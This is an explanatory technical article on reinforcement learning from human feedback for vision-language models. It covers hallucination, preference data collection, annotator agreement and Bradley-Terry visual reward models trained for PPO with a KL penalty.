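# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for vision-language models: visual reward models and PPO with a KL penalty

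## What the method is and why it is used on models that see images

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method largely on text-only language models, and since 2023 they have also applied it to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its main use in these models is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support.

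Hallucinations are common, and they include wrong colours, counts and positions as well as objects that are not in the image. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, report that 30% of the text from InstructBLIP, then one of the strongest open models, was hallucinated. In OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a tester of a tool for blind people reports that it described, with great confidence, a menu item that was not on the menu. Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, still find multimodal models prone to hallucination when the correct response depends on subtle visual details.

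A small case shows what is at stake. A photograph shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with nobody on it. The question is "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle?" Consider three answers:

- Answer A: nobody is riding the motorcycle.
- Answer B: the rider is a man.
- Answer C: a fluent paragraph about a young woman in a red helmet and leather jacket, leaning into a bend with her hair blowing behind her.

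The photograph and question come from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which describes the training of LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model with a published account of RLHF. Answer A agrees with the paper's reference answer. The model produced Answer B after fine-tuning on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. LLaVA, the starting model, described the rider as a woman. Answer C is made up, but it illustrates a real difficulty, since a long, well-written false answer can read better than a short true one.

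### How a vision-language model produces an answer

LLaVA-RLHF keeps LLaVA's three-part architecture. The first part is an image encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. The larger LLaVA-RLHF model takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which makes 24 by 24, or 576, squares.

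A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors that represent pieces of text. A projection layer therefore converts the image vectors into the language model's vector space. In LLaVA, this layer is a single matrix multiplication. The language model (Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters) then processes the converted vectors alongside the question, much as it would process text. If the encoder did not capture a detail, such as the lettering on a distant sign, the language model cannot recover it.

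The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens already written. It picks one, appends it and repeats until it picks a token that ends the answer. Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question and $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of the whole answer is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

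$$\pi(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, this distribution $\pi$ is called the policy. It is the vision-language model itself, seen as probabilities over answers. Because the model samples from these probabilities, it can give answer A on one run and answer B on the next, so people can be shown two answers to the same question.

The formula also shows one way hallucinations arise. Every token depends on the earlier tokens as well as on the image. Once an answer begins "The person riding the motorcycle is a", the next word is almost bound to be "man" or "woman", whatever the photograph shows. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the problem comes from generating text rather than from perceiving the image. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs,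 then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. It often correctly answered "no". Deleting the objects it denied cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49% to 36%. Because they asked only about invented objects, a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on this test. Even so, the result suggests that part of the problem comes from how the model generates text, which further training could change without a better encoder.

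### Why fine-tuning on example answers leaves hallucinations

Developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a vision-language model to answer questions. They collect images and questions with example answers, then train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. In the conference version of their paper, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) trace hallucination to two weaknesses of SFT.

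One problem with training a model to imitate examples is that the examples can be wrong. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 150,000 training examples, using captions and the positions of labelled objects without access to the pictures. The resulting conversations are plausible, but some include details that are not in the photographs, and automatic filters cannot easily find these errors. A model that imitates such answers learns to add plausible details too.

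Better training examples did not prevent answer B. It came from a model that Sun and colleagues had trained on an improved mixture, which included about 122,000 items from existing human annotations: yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions tied to regions of the image.

The other weakness remains even when every example is correct. The person who writes an example answer sees the photograph in full detail and does not know which details the model's image vectors capture. Suppose the example mentions three limousines in a car park, but the vectors encode only that some vehicles are present. Training still raises the probability of "three limousines". Because the vectors do not contain the number, the model can fit the example only by learning what tends to appear in similar car parks, so it learns to guess and to present the guess as an observation.

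Several experiments support this, some more strongly than others. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 2,500 and 10,000 image descriptions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They then tested it on POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is present. The fine-tuned model scored below its original 85.87, and its score fell further with more data, even though Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.91. Qwen3-VL-8B also makes mistakes, so errors in its descriptions may explain part of the drop.

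Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the cause in *ReflectCAP*, because they used 9,647 detailed captions written by people. Fine-tuning on these lowered the share of correct statements in the captions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 68.3% to 57.1%, and in those of InternVL3.5-4B from 64.1% to 58.2%, while adding little detail. When they replaced the human captions with machine-written ones for the same images, designed to describe only what the model could perceive, accuracy rose slightly above the starting point for both models, so neither the images nor fine-tuning itself caused the drop.

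If a model guesses because its training captions include details it can't see, removing those details should reduce the guessing. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Visual Gap*. They questioned each model repeatedly about the details in its training captions, found the ones it often got wrong, and had another language model edit them out, so that "three limousines" became "vehicles". With LLaVA-7B and human-written captions, the share of statements that human raters found to contradict the image fell from 33.4% to 17.1%. This is a large drop, though the raters saw only 20 images per model. But the captions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and the share of the true details they covered fell from 48.1% to 31.8%.

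Editing the examples to fit each model is possible, but it teaches the model to leave things out, and imitation cannot penalise a wrong guess. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of departure from the example.

### The three stages and what the training maximises

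RLHF keeps supervised fine-tuning and adds two stages after it.

1. Supervised fine-tuning produces a model that can hold a conversation about an image. The developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model. The policy starts out identical to this copy and then changes.
2. In reward modelling, people look at an image, a question and two answers, and choose the better answer. A visual reward model learns to predict their choices. It takes the image, the question and one answer, and returns a single number. For the motorcycle photograph it should score A above both B and C.
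3. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers questions about images, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable in small steps. People label nothing at this stage.

The third stage seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(I, x, y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi,\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

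Here $r(I,x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$ about image $I$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the images and questions in the training set and the policy's answers to them. $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when the two are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. If $\beta$ is zero, training maximizes only the score, and if it is very high, the policy barely changes.

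The second term, the KL penalty, is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, trained on a limited set of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing text unlike anything in those comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, gives the same reason and warns that tuning the penalty can change how the final model behaves. The penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. If the scores favour answer C over answer A, training still pushes the policy towards C, only more slowly.

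In principle, comparisons help with both weaknesses of fine-tuning. The labellers see the photograph, so they can reject a plausible detail that is not in it. They also judge answers that the model itself wrote, so its wrong guesses count against it. In an example from Yanuka and colleagues, a model asked for the number of limousines gets it right four times in ten. Suppose a correct count earns one point, a wrong count loses one, and an answer that mentions only "several vehicles" earns nothing. Guessing then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the vaguer answer is the better choice. Under imitation, the target is "three" every time. But the vaguer answer scores better only if the labellers, and the reward model trained on their judgments, rate it above a wrong guess. If they rate the wrong guess higher because it is more detailed, the same training rewards guessing.

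### From text to images

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and began using it on language models in 2019. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source text, so the models trained on their labels learned to copy.

A year later Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, supervised their labellers more closely and trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. OpenAI's companion article, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, already makes the argument about guessing for text, saying that a model that learns to predict what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure.

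Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure from summaries to general instructions. They trained InstructGPT in the three stages described above, and about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. These tasks are the nearest text equivalent to describing a photograph, so the result looks encouraging, but according to Gunjal and colleagues, the same work found that RLHF reduced hallucination in a 6-billion-parameter model and increased it in the 175-billion-parameter one.

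In August 2023, Gunjal and colleagues had people mark the false passages in 16,000 image descriptions and trained visual reward models on the marks. They used these models only to pick the best of many finished answers, not for reinforcement learning. LLaVA-RLHF, by Sun and colleagues in September 2023, was the first published work to run reinforcement learning against a visual reward model. It used 10,000 comparisons that cost about $3,000. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had already finished training in 2022. OpenAI says this training included RLHF but does not describe how it was done.

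The method is still in use, though it now has competitors. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) compares PPO with newer methods that omit the separate reward model or PPO's value model, a network that predicts the reward still to come. Keeping both models takes a lot of compute. The paper also criticizes PPO and several of the newer methods for giving a whole answer one score, when the hallucination may be a few words in an otherwise faithful description. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) trains a current open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, with PPO, a value model and a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model, much as LLaVA-RLHF did. The reward has changed, and in the standard PPO run it depends on whether the answer is correct.

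## Collecting preference comparisons about images

The reward model learns what people prefer only from comparisons, so the developers' choice of images, answers and annotators limits what it can learn. Sun and colleagues describe in unusual detail a small set of human-labelled comparisons made for LLaVA-RLHF. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one.

### Choosing the images and questions

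The cheapest source is data the developers already have. Before fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues set aside 60,000 of LLaVA's conversations about photographs, 10,000 for comparisons and 50,000 for reinforcement learning. Holding conversations back helps because a model that has trained on one may reproduce the example answer instead of making its usual mistakes. Drawing both sets from the same source also trains the reward model on the kind of question whose answers it will later score. However, such data covers a narrow range. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that reward models trained on these sets, which consist mostly of natural photographs and everyday dialogue, give poor signals on mathematics and charts.

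MM-RLHF pooled more than 10 million questions and cut them to about 30,000. Questions with short answers made up 84% of the image pool, so it sampled long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice questions in the ratio 4:5:1. It then sorted the images into 100 clusters by their CLIP vectors and drew from every cluster. It kept questions with near-identical wording, because the same question can have a different answer for a different picture. The final set also includes 4,235 questions about videos and 1,999 about safety.

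Large pools contain faulty questions. One geometry problem in MM-RLHF was to find the length of a side, but it didn't give enough information to do so. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of their wrong answers first. The human annotators noticed that the problem had no solution. But questions with a false premise, such as the one about the motorcycle's rider, are worth keeping because they do have a correct answer and expose the behavior that training should remove.

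### Sampling the two answers

Sun and colleagues kept each conversation up to its last question and had their fine-tuned model answer that question afresh, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much the samples vary. If the model gives token $v$ the raw score $z_v$, it picks that token with probability

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Sampling at $T = 1$ uses the model's ordinary probabilities, and a lower temperature favours the more likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T = 1$ have about 88% and 12% at $T = 0.7$. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, which leaves little to compare. At high temperatures, it writes odd text that the policy will rarely produce later, so labels on that text are of little use.

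Sampling both answers from the model under training shows annotators the mistakes that model makes. It also gives the answers a shared style, so the label has to reflect their content. In its main text, the LLaVA-RLHF paper says the answers came from the fine-tuned model, but in an appendix it says they came from the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. If the appendix is right, the reward model learned from the mistakes of a weaker model than the one whose answers it later scored.

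The answers can instead come from other models. For image questions, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters. In their tests, small models sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples, and strong models supply correct answers to such questions. But when answers come from different models, the preferred one tends to come from the better model, so a reward model can learn to recognise that model's style without using the image.

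Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *DT2IT-MRM*. For each question, they sample all the answers from one randomly chosen model. If every answer is good, they add noise to the image and have the same model produce a worse answer. If every answer is bad, they have a stronger model write a better one using the reference answer.

### Showing the answers and recording the choice

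Sun and colleagues showed workers the image, the conversation so far and both answers. The workers picked the answer with fewer hallucinations, and picked the more helpful one only if they judged the two tied on hallucinations. This order prevents a long, confident description from winning on helpfulness when it is false, but it also means that a dull answer with no errors beats a rich answer with one small error.

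The team hired 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, after a five-question qualifying test. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, according to the main text, and $5,000 including trials, according to the appendix. On a held-out set, the workers agreed with each other 69% of the time.

Half the workers labelled about 278 items or fewer, while one labelled 4,006. The average of 540 items per worker implies about 15,000 labels in total, more than the 10,000 comparisons in the dataset. Trials and repeated labels might explain the gap, but the paper gives no explanation. The busiest worker supplied about a quarter of all the labels, or two-fifths of the dataset if all of that person's work went into it. A reward model would learn that person's habits along with everyone else's, and testing it on labels from the same workers would not reveal them.

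Choosing between two answers is quick, but other formats capture more information. For Llama 3.1, Meta used seven-point ratings and let annotators edit the chosen answer, according to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025). A graded rating separates a clear win from a near tie, though annotators may use the scale differently. Annotators can also mark false passages, as they did for Gunjal and colleagues, or correct them, as in the RLHF-V dataset.

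MM-RLHF's annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked all the answers and gave reasons. Ranking makes better use of the time spent studying an image because four ranked answers yield up to six pairs. Ranking answers to 30,000 questions produced more than 120,000 pairs. Over 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight experts checked their work.

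Ties also need a rule. Discarding them wastes the annotators' work. MM-RLHF's annotators instead wrote a correct answer when all the answers were poor, and inserted a deliberate error when all were good. This keeps the question in the dataset, but a person has then written or altered one of the two answers being compared.

### Why annotators disagree

A labeller can check a summary by searching the source text for each statement, but checking each claim about an image can mean finding an object, counting objects, reading a sign or judging which of two things is in front. For questions with long answers, MM-RLHF's annotators needed an average of six to eight minutes or more per question. The dataset has 9,575 such questions about images, or roughly 1,000 to 1,300 hours of work.

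Long answers also mix true and false claims. Sun and colleagues showed their workers an example with two descriptions of a crowded street. One mentioned an Apple store and parked vehicles that were not there. The other mentioned a man with an umbrella, though nobody in the picture was holding one. The official label reasonably favoured the umbrella answer because it had fewer errors, but the label does not record which claims were wrong. Training on it raises the score of the whole answer, including the umbrella, so the reward model can learn that an invented umbrella is a fault only from other comparisons.

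A second example from the same instructions has the wrong label. The question was how a cat benefits from its sleeping place. Response 1 described the cat's front paws as tucked under its chest, and Response 2 described a soft, enclosed couch in more general terms. According to the explanation given to workers, Response 1 contained a hallucination, because the paws were in front of the chest, and Response 2 was factual. Yet the label above that explanation was "Response 1 has fewer hallucinations."

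The label is probably the mistake, since a diagram elsewhere in the paper shows the same pair with Response 2's text as the winner. The workers' form made such mistakes easy because it called the answers A and B in one place and Response 1 and Response 2 in another. The example also depends on the position of a cat's paws, which a careful worker could miss. Either kind of mistake produces label noise, meaning labels that do not match the judgement the instructions ask for.

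People agree much more when the task is narrower. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators marked single answers to image questions as correct or incorrect, and pairs of annotators agreed 98.3% of the time. Annotators can often agree by chance when most answers are correct, but agreement corrected for chance was also high, at 0.86 out of 1. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people choosing between text-only answers. The questions and annotators differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from weighing one imperfect answer against another, and that the image adds to the difficulty.

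### Labels from people, models and rules

Human labels are expensive, so most recent datasets get their labels in other ways, mainly by having a judge model grade the answers, deliberately inserting an error into one answer, or using a program to check answers against a known solution. People may design the procedure or write the reference answers, but these labels are not human feedback because no person chose between the two answers.

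Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V as the judge in *VLFeedback*. They had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each of 82,400 instructions, and GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The ratings produced 399,400 preference pairs at a cost of 0.4 cents per instruction. On 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

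That result supports using GPT-4V as a cheap substitute for one more annotator. It does not show that the labels are correct, because the model and the people could make the same mistakes. Some of the disagreements also arose because GPT-4V misread the image. Newer models do not always agree with people more often. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that, on 170 pairs that MM-RLHF's annotators had ranked, GPT-5.2 chose the preferred answer in 68% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 82%.

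RLAIF-V uses open models as judges and makes their task easier by splitting each answer into separate claims for the model to check individually. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object that these open models are too weak to give reliable labels. They also argue that GPT-4V and similar judges cannot reliably rank answers to questions they cannot answer themselves.

Their own pipeline therefore gives GPT-5.2 the reference answer. Judges can also favour an answer because of its place in the list, so GPT-5.2 scores the answers once together and once separately. The team keeps only the pairs that both rounds order the same way. Adding the second round cut the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, but the reward model's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.7%.

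When the rejected answer is made by inserting errors, the label is known from the start. POVID keeps an existing answer as the preferred one and corrupts a copy to make the rejected one. *VaPR* (2025) describes a newer set of edited answers, and people who checked 500 of its pairs found that 97% met the criteria. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses no annotators and pairs web captions with altered versions for the same image. Such labels can be very clean, but the errors are not ones the policy made, and a reward model may learn to spot traces of editing instead of checking the image.

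Verifiers work when a question has a definite answer. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) built 35,000 preference pairs without human annotation by sampling several models repeatedly on video questions with known answers. Checking a final answer takes little work and is consistent, but it ignores the rest of the response. A response that counts three limousines correctly but invents their colour would pass. Verifiers also can't judge responses to requests without a definite answer, such as describing a photograph.

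Developers often mix these sources. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o for general questions and documents, and verifiers for mathematics and instruction following. They also used existing public datasets.

| Dataset | What decides the label | Human feedback? | Size | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowd workers choose between two answers | Yes | 10,000 comparisons | 69% between workers |
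| MM-RLHF | Annotators rank several answers | Yes, apart from the pairs made to break ties | Over 120,000 pairs | None given |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V rates each answer | No | 399,400 pairs | 76% between GPT-4V and people |
| RLAIF-V | Open models check the claims in each answer | No | About 83,000 pairs | – |
| POVID | One answer contains an inserted error | No | 17,200 pairs | – |
| Video pairs with known answers | Answers are checked against the solution | No | 35,000 pairs | – |

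New human datasets still appear, but they can be very small. For *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers recruited people through the survey platform Prolific to answer multiple-choice questions about images based on a stated preference. They kept only the 112 questions with a majority answer, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases where people really differ.

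An experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues indicates how much label quality matters. They trained a reward model on 470,000 pairs of their own and measured its accuracy on three benchmarks. Adding five public datasets, including MM-RLHF, VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and POVID, doubled the data but lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. After they filtered and relabelled the public data, accuracy reached 80.5%.

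They conclude that the public datasets contain considerable noise, which is probably right but does not fully explain the conflict. The unfiltered data raised accuracy on the benchmark drawn from MM-RLHF from 84.7% to 92.9%, so the datasets may also define a better answer differently. The clean-up also flipped some of the original labels when reward models outvoted them, so human labels that go through it are no longer purely human feedback.

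### What 69% agreement implies for the reward model

Sun and colleagues' reward model picked the workers' preferred answer in 65% of the validation comparisons, which they describe as close to the 69% agreement between workers. Whether a reward model could exceed 69% depends on why the workers disagreed.

Suppose first that every comparison has one truly better answer, that each worker finds it with the same probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

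$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

For $a = 0.69$, $p$ is about 0.81. A perfect reward model would then match only 81% of the labels, because the rest are wrong. The same assumptions let us correct the measured 65%. If the reward model is right with probability $q$, and its mistakes are independent of the workers', it matches a label with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. Setting this to 0.65 gives a $q$ of about 0.74.

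Suppose instead that 38% of the comparisons are so clear that everyone agrees, and the other 62% are so close that each worker picks at random. Agreement is again 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.69. But no model can predict a random choice, so the best possible accuracy is also 69%. A model that scores 65% is right on about nine in ten of the clear comparisons.

These are the two extremes. For each comparison, let $m$ be the share of workers who would choose the more popular answer. A reward model's accuracy ceiling is the average of $m$, while agreement is the average of $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. An agreement rate of 69% is compatible with any ceiling from 69% to 81%. This assumes that workers can't label a comparison as a tie, and that the validation labels come from the same mix of workers as the labels used to measure agreement. With 500 validation comparisons, the 65% is uncertain by about four points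 either way.

Developers can find out which case is closer to theirs by having several people label the same few hundred comparisons. If the disagreements are spread evenly, extra labels are worth buying, because with $p = 0.81$ the majority of three workers is right about 90% of the time. If the disagreements cluster on certain comparisons, more votes on those will not help, and the money is better spent on new images or clearer instructions.

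The ceiling applies to accuracy measured against noisy labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a reward model can rank answers better than the individual workers who labeled its training data. But the model also learns the mistakes that workers share. If most of them overlook small false details in long answers, the model will too, and its accuracy on their labels will not reveal the problem.

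## Building and training the visual reward model

The comparisons record which of two answers people preferred, but PPO needs a score for each new answer. The visual reward model provides that score. Developers build one by replacing the last layer of a vision-language model with a layer that outputs a single number, then training the model on the comparisons.

### From a vision-language model to a single score

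At each token, a vision-language model computes a vector called the hidden state, which summarises the image, the question and the text so far. In Molmo2-4B, an open model from 2026, this vector has 2,560 numbers. The final layer turns the vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

Sun and colleagues copied their fine-tuned model and replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number. If $h$ is the hidden state, the reward is

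$$r(I, x, y) = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are new, while the rest of the network keeps what it has already learned about images and language. Sun and colleagues take $h$ from the last token because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole answer. If the answer about the motorcycle ends by mentioning a red helmet that isn't in the image, a vector from the middle of the answer can't reflect the error.

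Zang and colleagues' reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, instead averages the hidden states of all tokens. The choice seems to matter little. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on a related design, and average accuracy was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the mean.

Some developers also add a second layer to the score head, the part that turns $h$ into a number. In *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two layers with a nonlinear function between them ranked 92.9% of the MM-RLHF test pairs correctly, against 87.1% for one linear layer. Two layers without the nonlinear function can compute only what one layer can, but they reached 90.0%. The test has only 170 pairs, so their 2.9-point lead over one layer is five pairs, and part of the gain from a second layer may be chance. Yang and colleagues found a gap of only 0.8 points between a linear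 head and their best two-layer head.

### Deriving the loss from the Bradley-Terry model

To train on comparisons, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a predicted preference. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength $s$ and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as $e^r$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

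$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Training looks for weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. For one comparison, with $r_w$ the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ the score of the other, the loss is

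$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A, the correct answer about the motorcycle, a score of 1.2 and answer B, which says the rider is a man, a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 0.690 probability that people prefer A. If the label is A, the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371. With the scores swapped, the predicted probability of the same label is 0.310 and the loss is 1.171.

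The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each pair changes the model. With $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-p$$

Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. Both changes are larger when the model gave the recorded choice a low probability.

| Preferred score minus other score | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Size of gradient |
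|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| −3.0 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

This concentrates training on the model's mistakes, but it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence. For example, the label in the sleeping cat comparison contradicted its own explanation. If a good reward model scores the factual answer 3 points higher, that wrong label produces a gradient about 20 times as large as the correct label would.

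If 81% of the people who label similar pairs prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.81, which requires a score difference of log(0.81/0.19) = 1.45. The score difference therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer, not how much better that answer is.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all answers to a question lie on one scale, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by a larger margin. Human choices don't always fit this assumption. For a set of video questions, Yang and colleagues combined about 94,000 human judgements into a graph of 57,998 preferences, and had to delete 22% of the preferences to remove cycles. Many of these conflicts probably arose because different people disagreed, which the model can treat as chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends the model for its simple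 loss but warns against treating it as a complete account of what people value.

### Why scores are not comparable across images

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so adding a constant $c(I,x)$ to the score of every answer to question $x$ about image $I$ does not change the loss. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 fit the motorcycle comparison exactly as well as 101.2 and 100.4. The data do determine the scale, since doubling the scores would raise the predicted preference from 0.690 to 0.832, but the zero point is arbitrary and can differ for every image and question. As *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* points out, a raw score therefore has no stable meaning across prompts.

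Zang and colleagues found that their reward model's average score differs among general questions, documents and reasoning tasks. Some of the difference may arise because the answers are worse on some tasks. But the training data contain no comparisons between an answer about a chart and an answer about a photograph, so the average scores can't show which task the policy does better on.

Adding the offset $c(I,x)$ changes the reward of every possible answer to a question by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But PPO's value model has to learn to predict these offsets, and until it does, they add noise to training.

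Offsets cause more trouble when developers use a score as an absolute measure. In one experiment, Zhang, Yang and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if it matched the known solution, and otherwise used the sigmoid $\sigma$ to convert its score to a reward between 0 and 1. If the scores for a question happen to be around +4, wrong answers get about 0.98, almost as much as right ones, whereas scores around −4 give them about 0.02.

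The scheme still outperformed either kind of reward alone on most of their tests. They ran it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. GRPO usually rescales the rewards within each group, which may have limited the damage.

One remedy is to add $\lambda(r_w + r_l)^2$ to the loss, which pulls the average of each pair of scores towards zero. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and $\lambda = 0.1$, this adds 0.256, while scores of 0.4 and −0.4 add nothing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised $\lambda$, so they left the term out. But their benchmarks only compare answers to the same question, so the results couldn't show whether the term makes scores more comparable across questions.

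The offsets are not completely arbitrary, because the same network scores every image. Zang and colleagues report that low scores often indicate faulty training examples, such as empty answers or text that does not match the picture. They support this with selected cases and give no error rate, so a low score is a reason to inspect an example but does not prove that it is faulty.

### Choosing the starting model

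A reward model inherits the weaknesses of the model it starts from. If the image encoder cannot capture the lettering on a sign, a reward model with the same encoder can't check the policy's answer about the sign against the image. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and they attributed this to the fine-tuned model it was initialized from.

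They therefore trained the smaller policy with a stronger reward model. The policy has 7 billion parameters and takes images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the reward model has 13 billion and takes images of 336 by 336, about 1.7 times as many pixels. Using this reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one raised the policy's score from 87.8 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades overall answer quality. But the score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, stayed at 1.8. It improved only after they gave the reward model more information, including image captions, and added rule-based penalties. A larger reward model that takes higher-resolution images may therefore make answers more appealing without making them more accurate.

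A larger reward model also increases the memory needed for the value model, which Sun and colleagues initialize from the reward model. PPO therefore needs two networks of 13 billion parameters, plus the policy and the reference model. The team fitted all four on one GPU with LoRA, which freezes a network's original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

Newer results suggest that the starting model's family matters more than its size. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, the one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 80.2% on image benchmarks and the one built on InternVL3-8B averaged 72.1%. Moving up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL added only 0.9 points. They didn't use the 32-billion-parameter reward model in reinforcement learning, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

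### Deciding what to train and for how long

Zang and colleagues freeze the image encoder and the projection layer and train only the language model and the score head. The frozen parts already connect images with text, so maintaining that connection requires no further captioning data. Freezing makes sense when there are few comparisons, because each label records only which of two answers won. At most, 10,000 labels contain 10,000 bits of information, which is very little for teaching an encoder to recognise new details. The unsupervised reward model of October 2026 keeps everything frozen except a linear score head.

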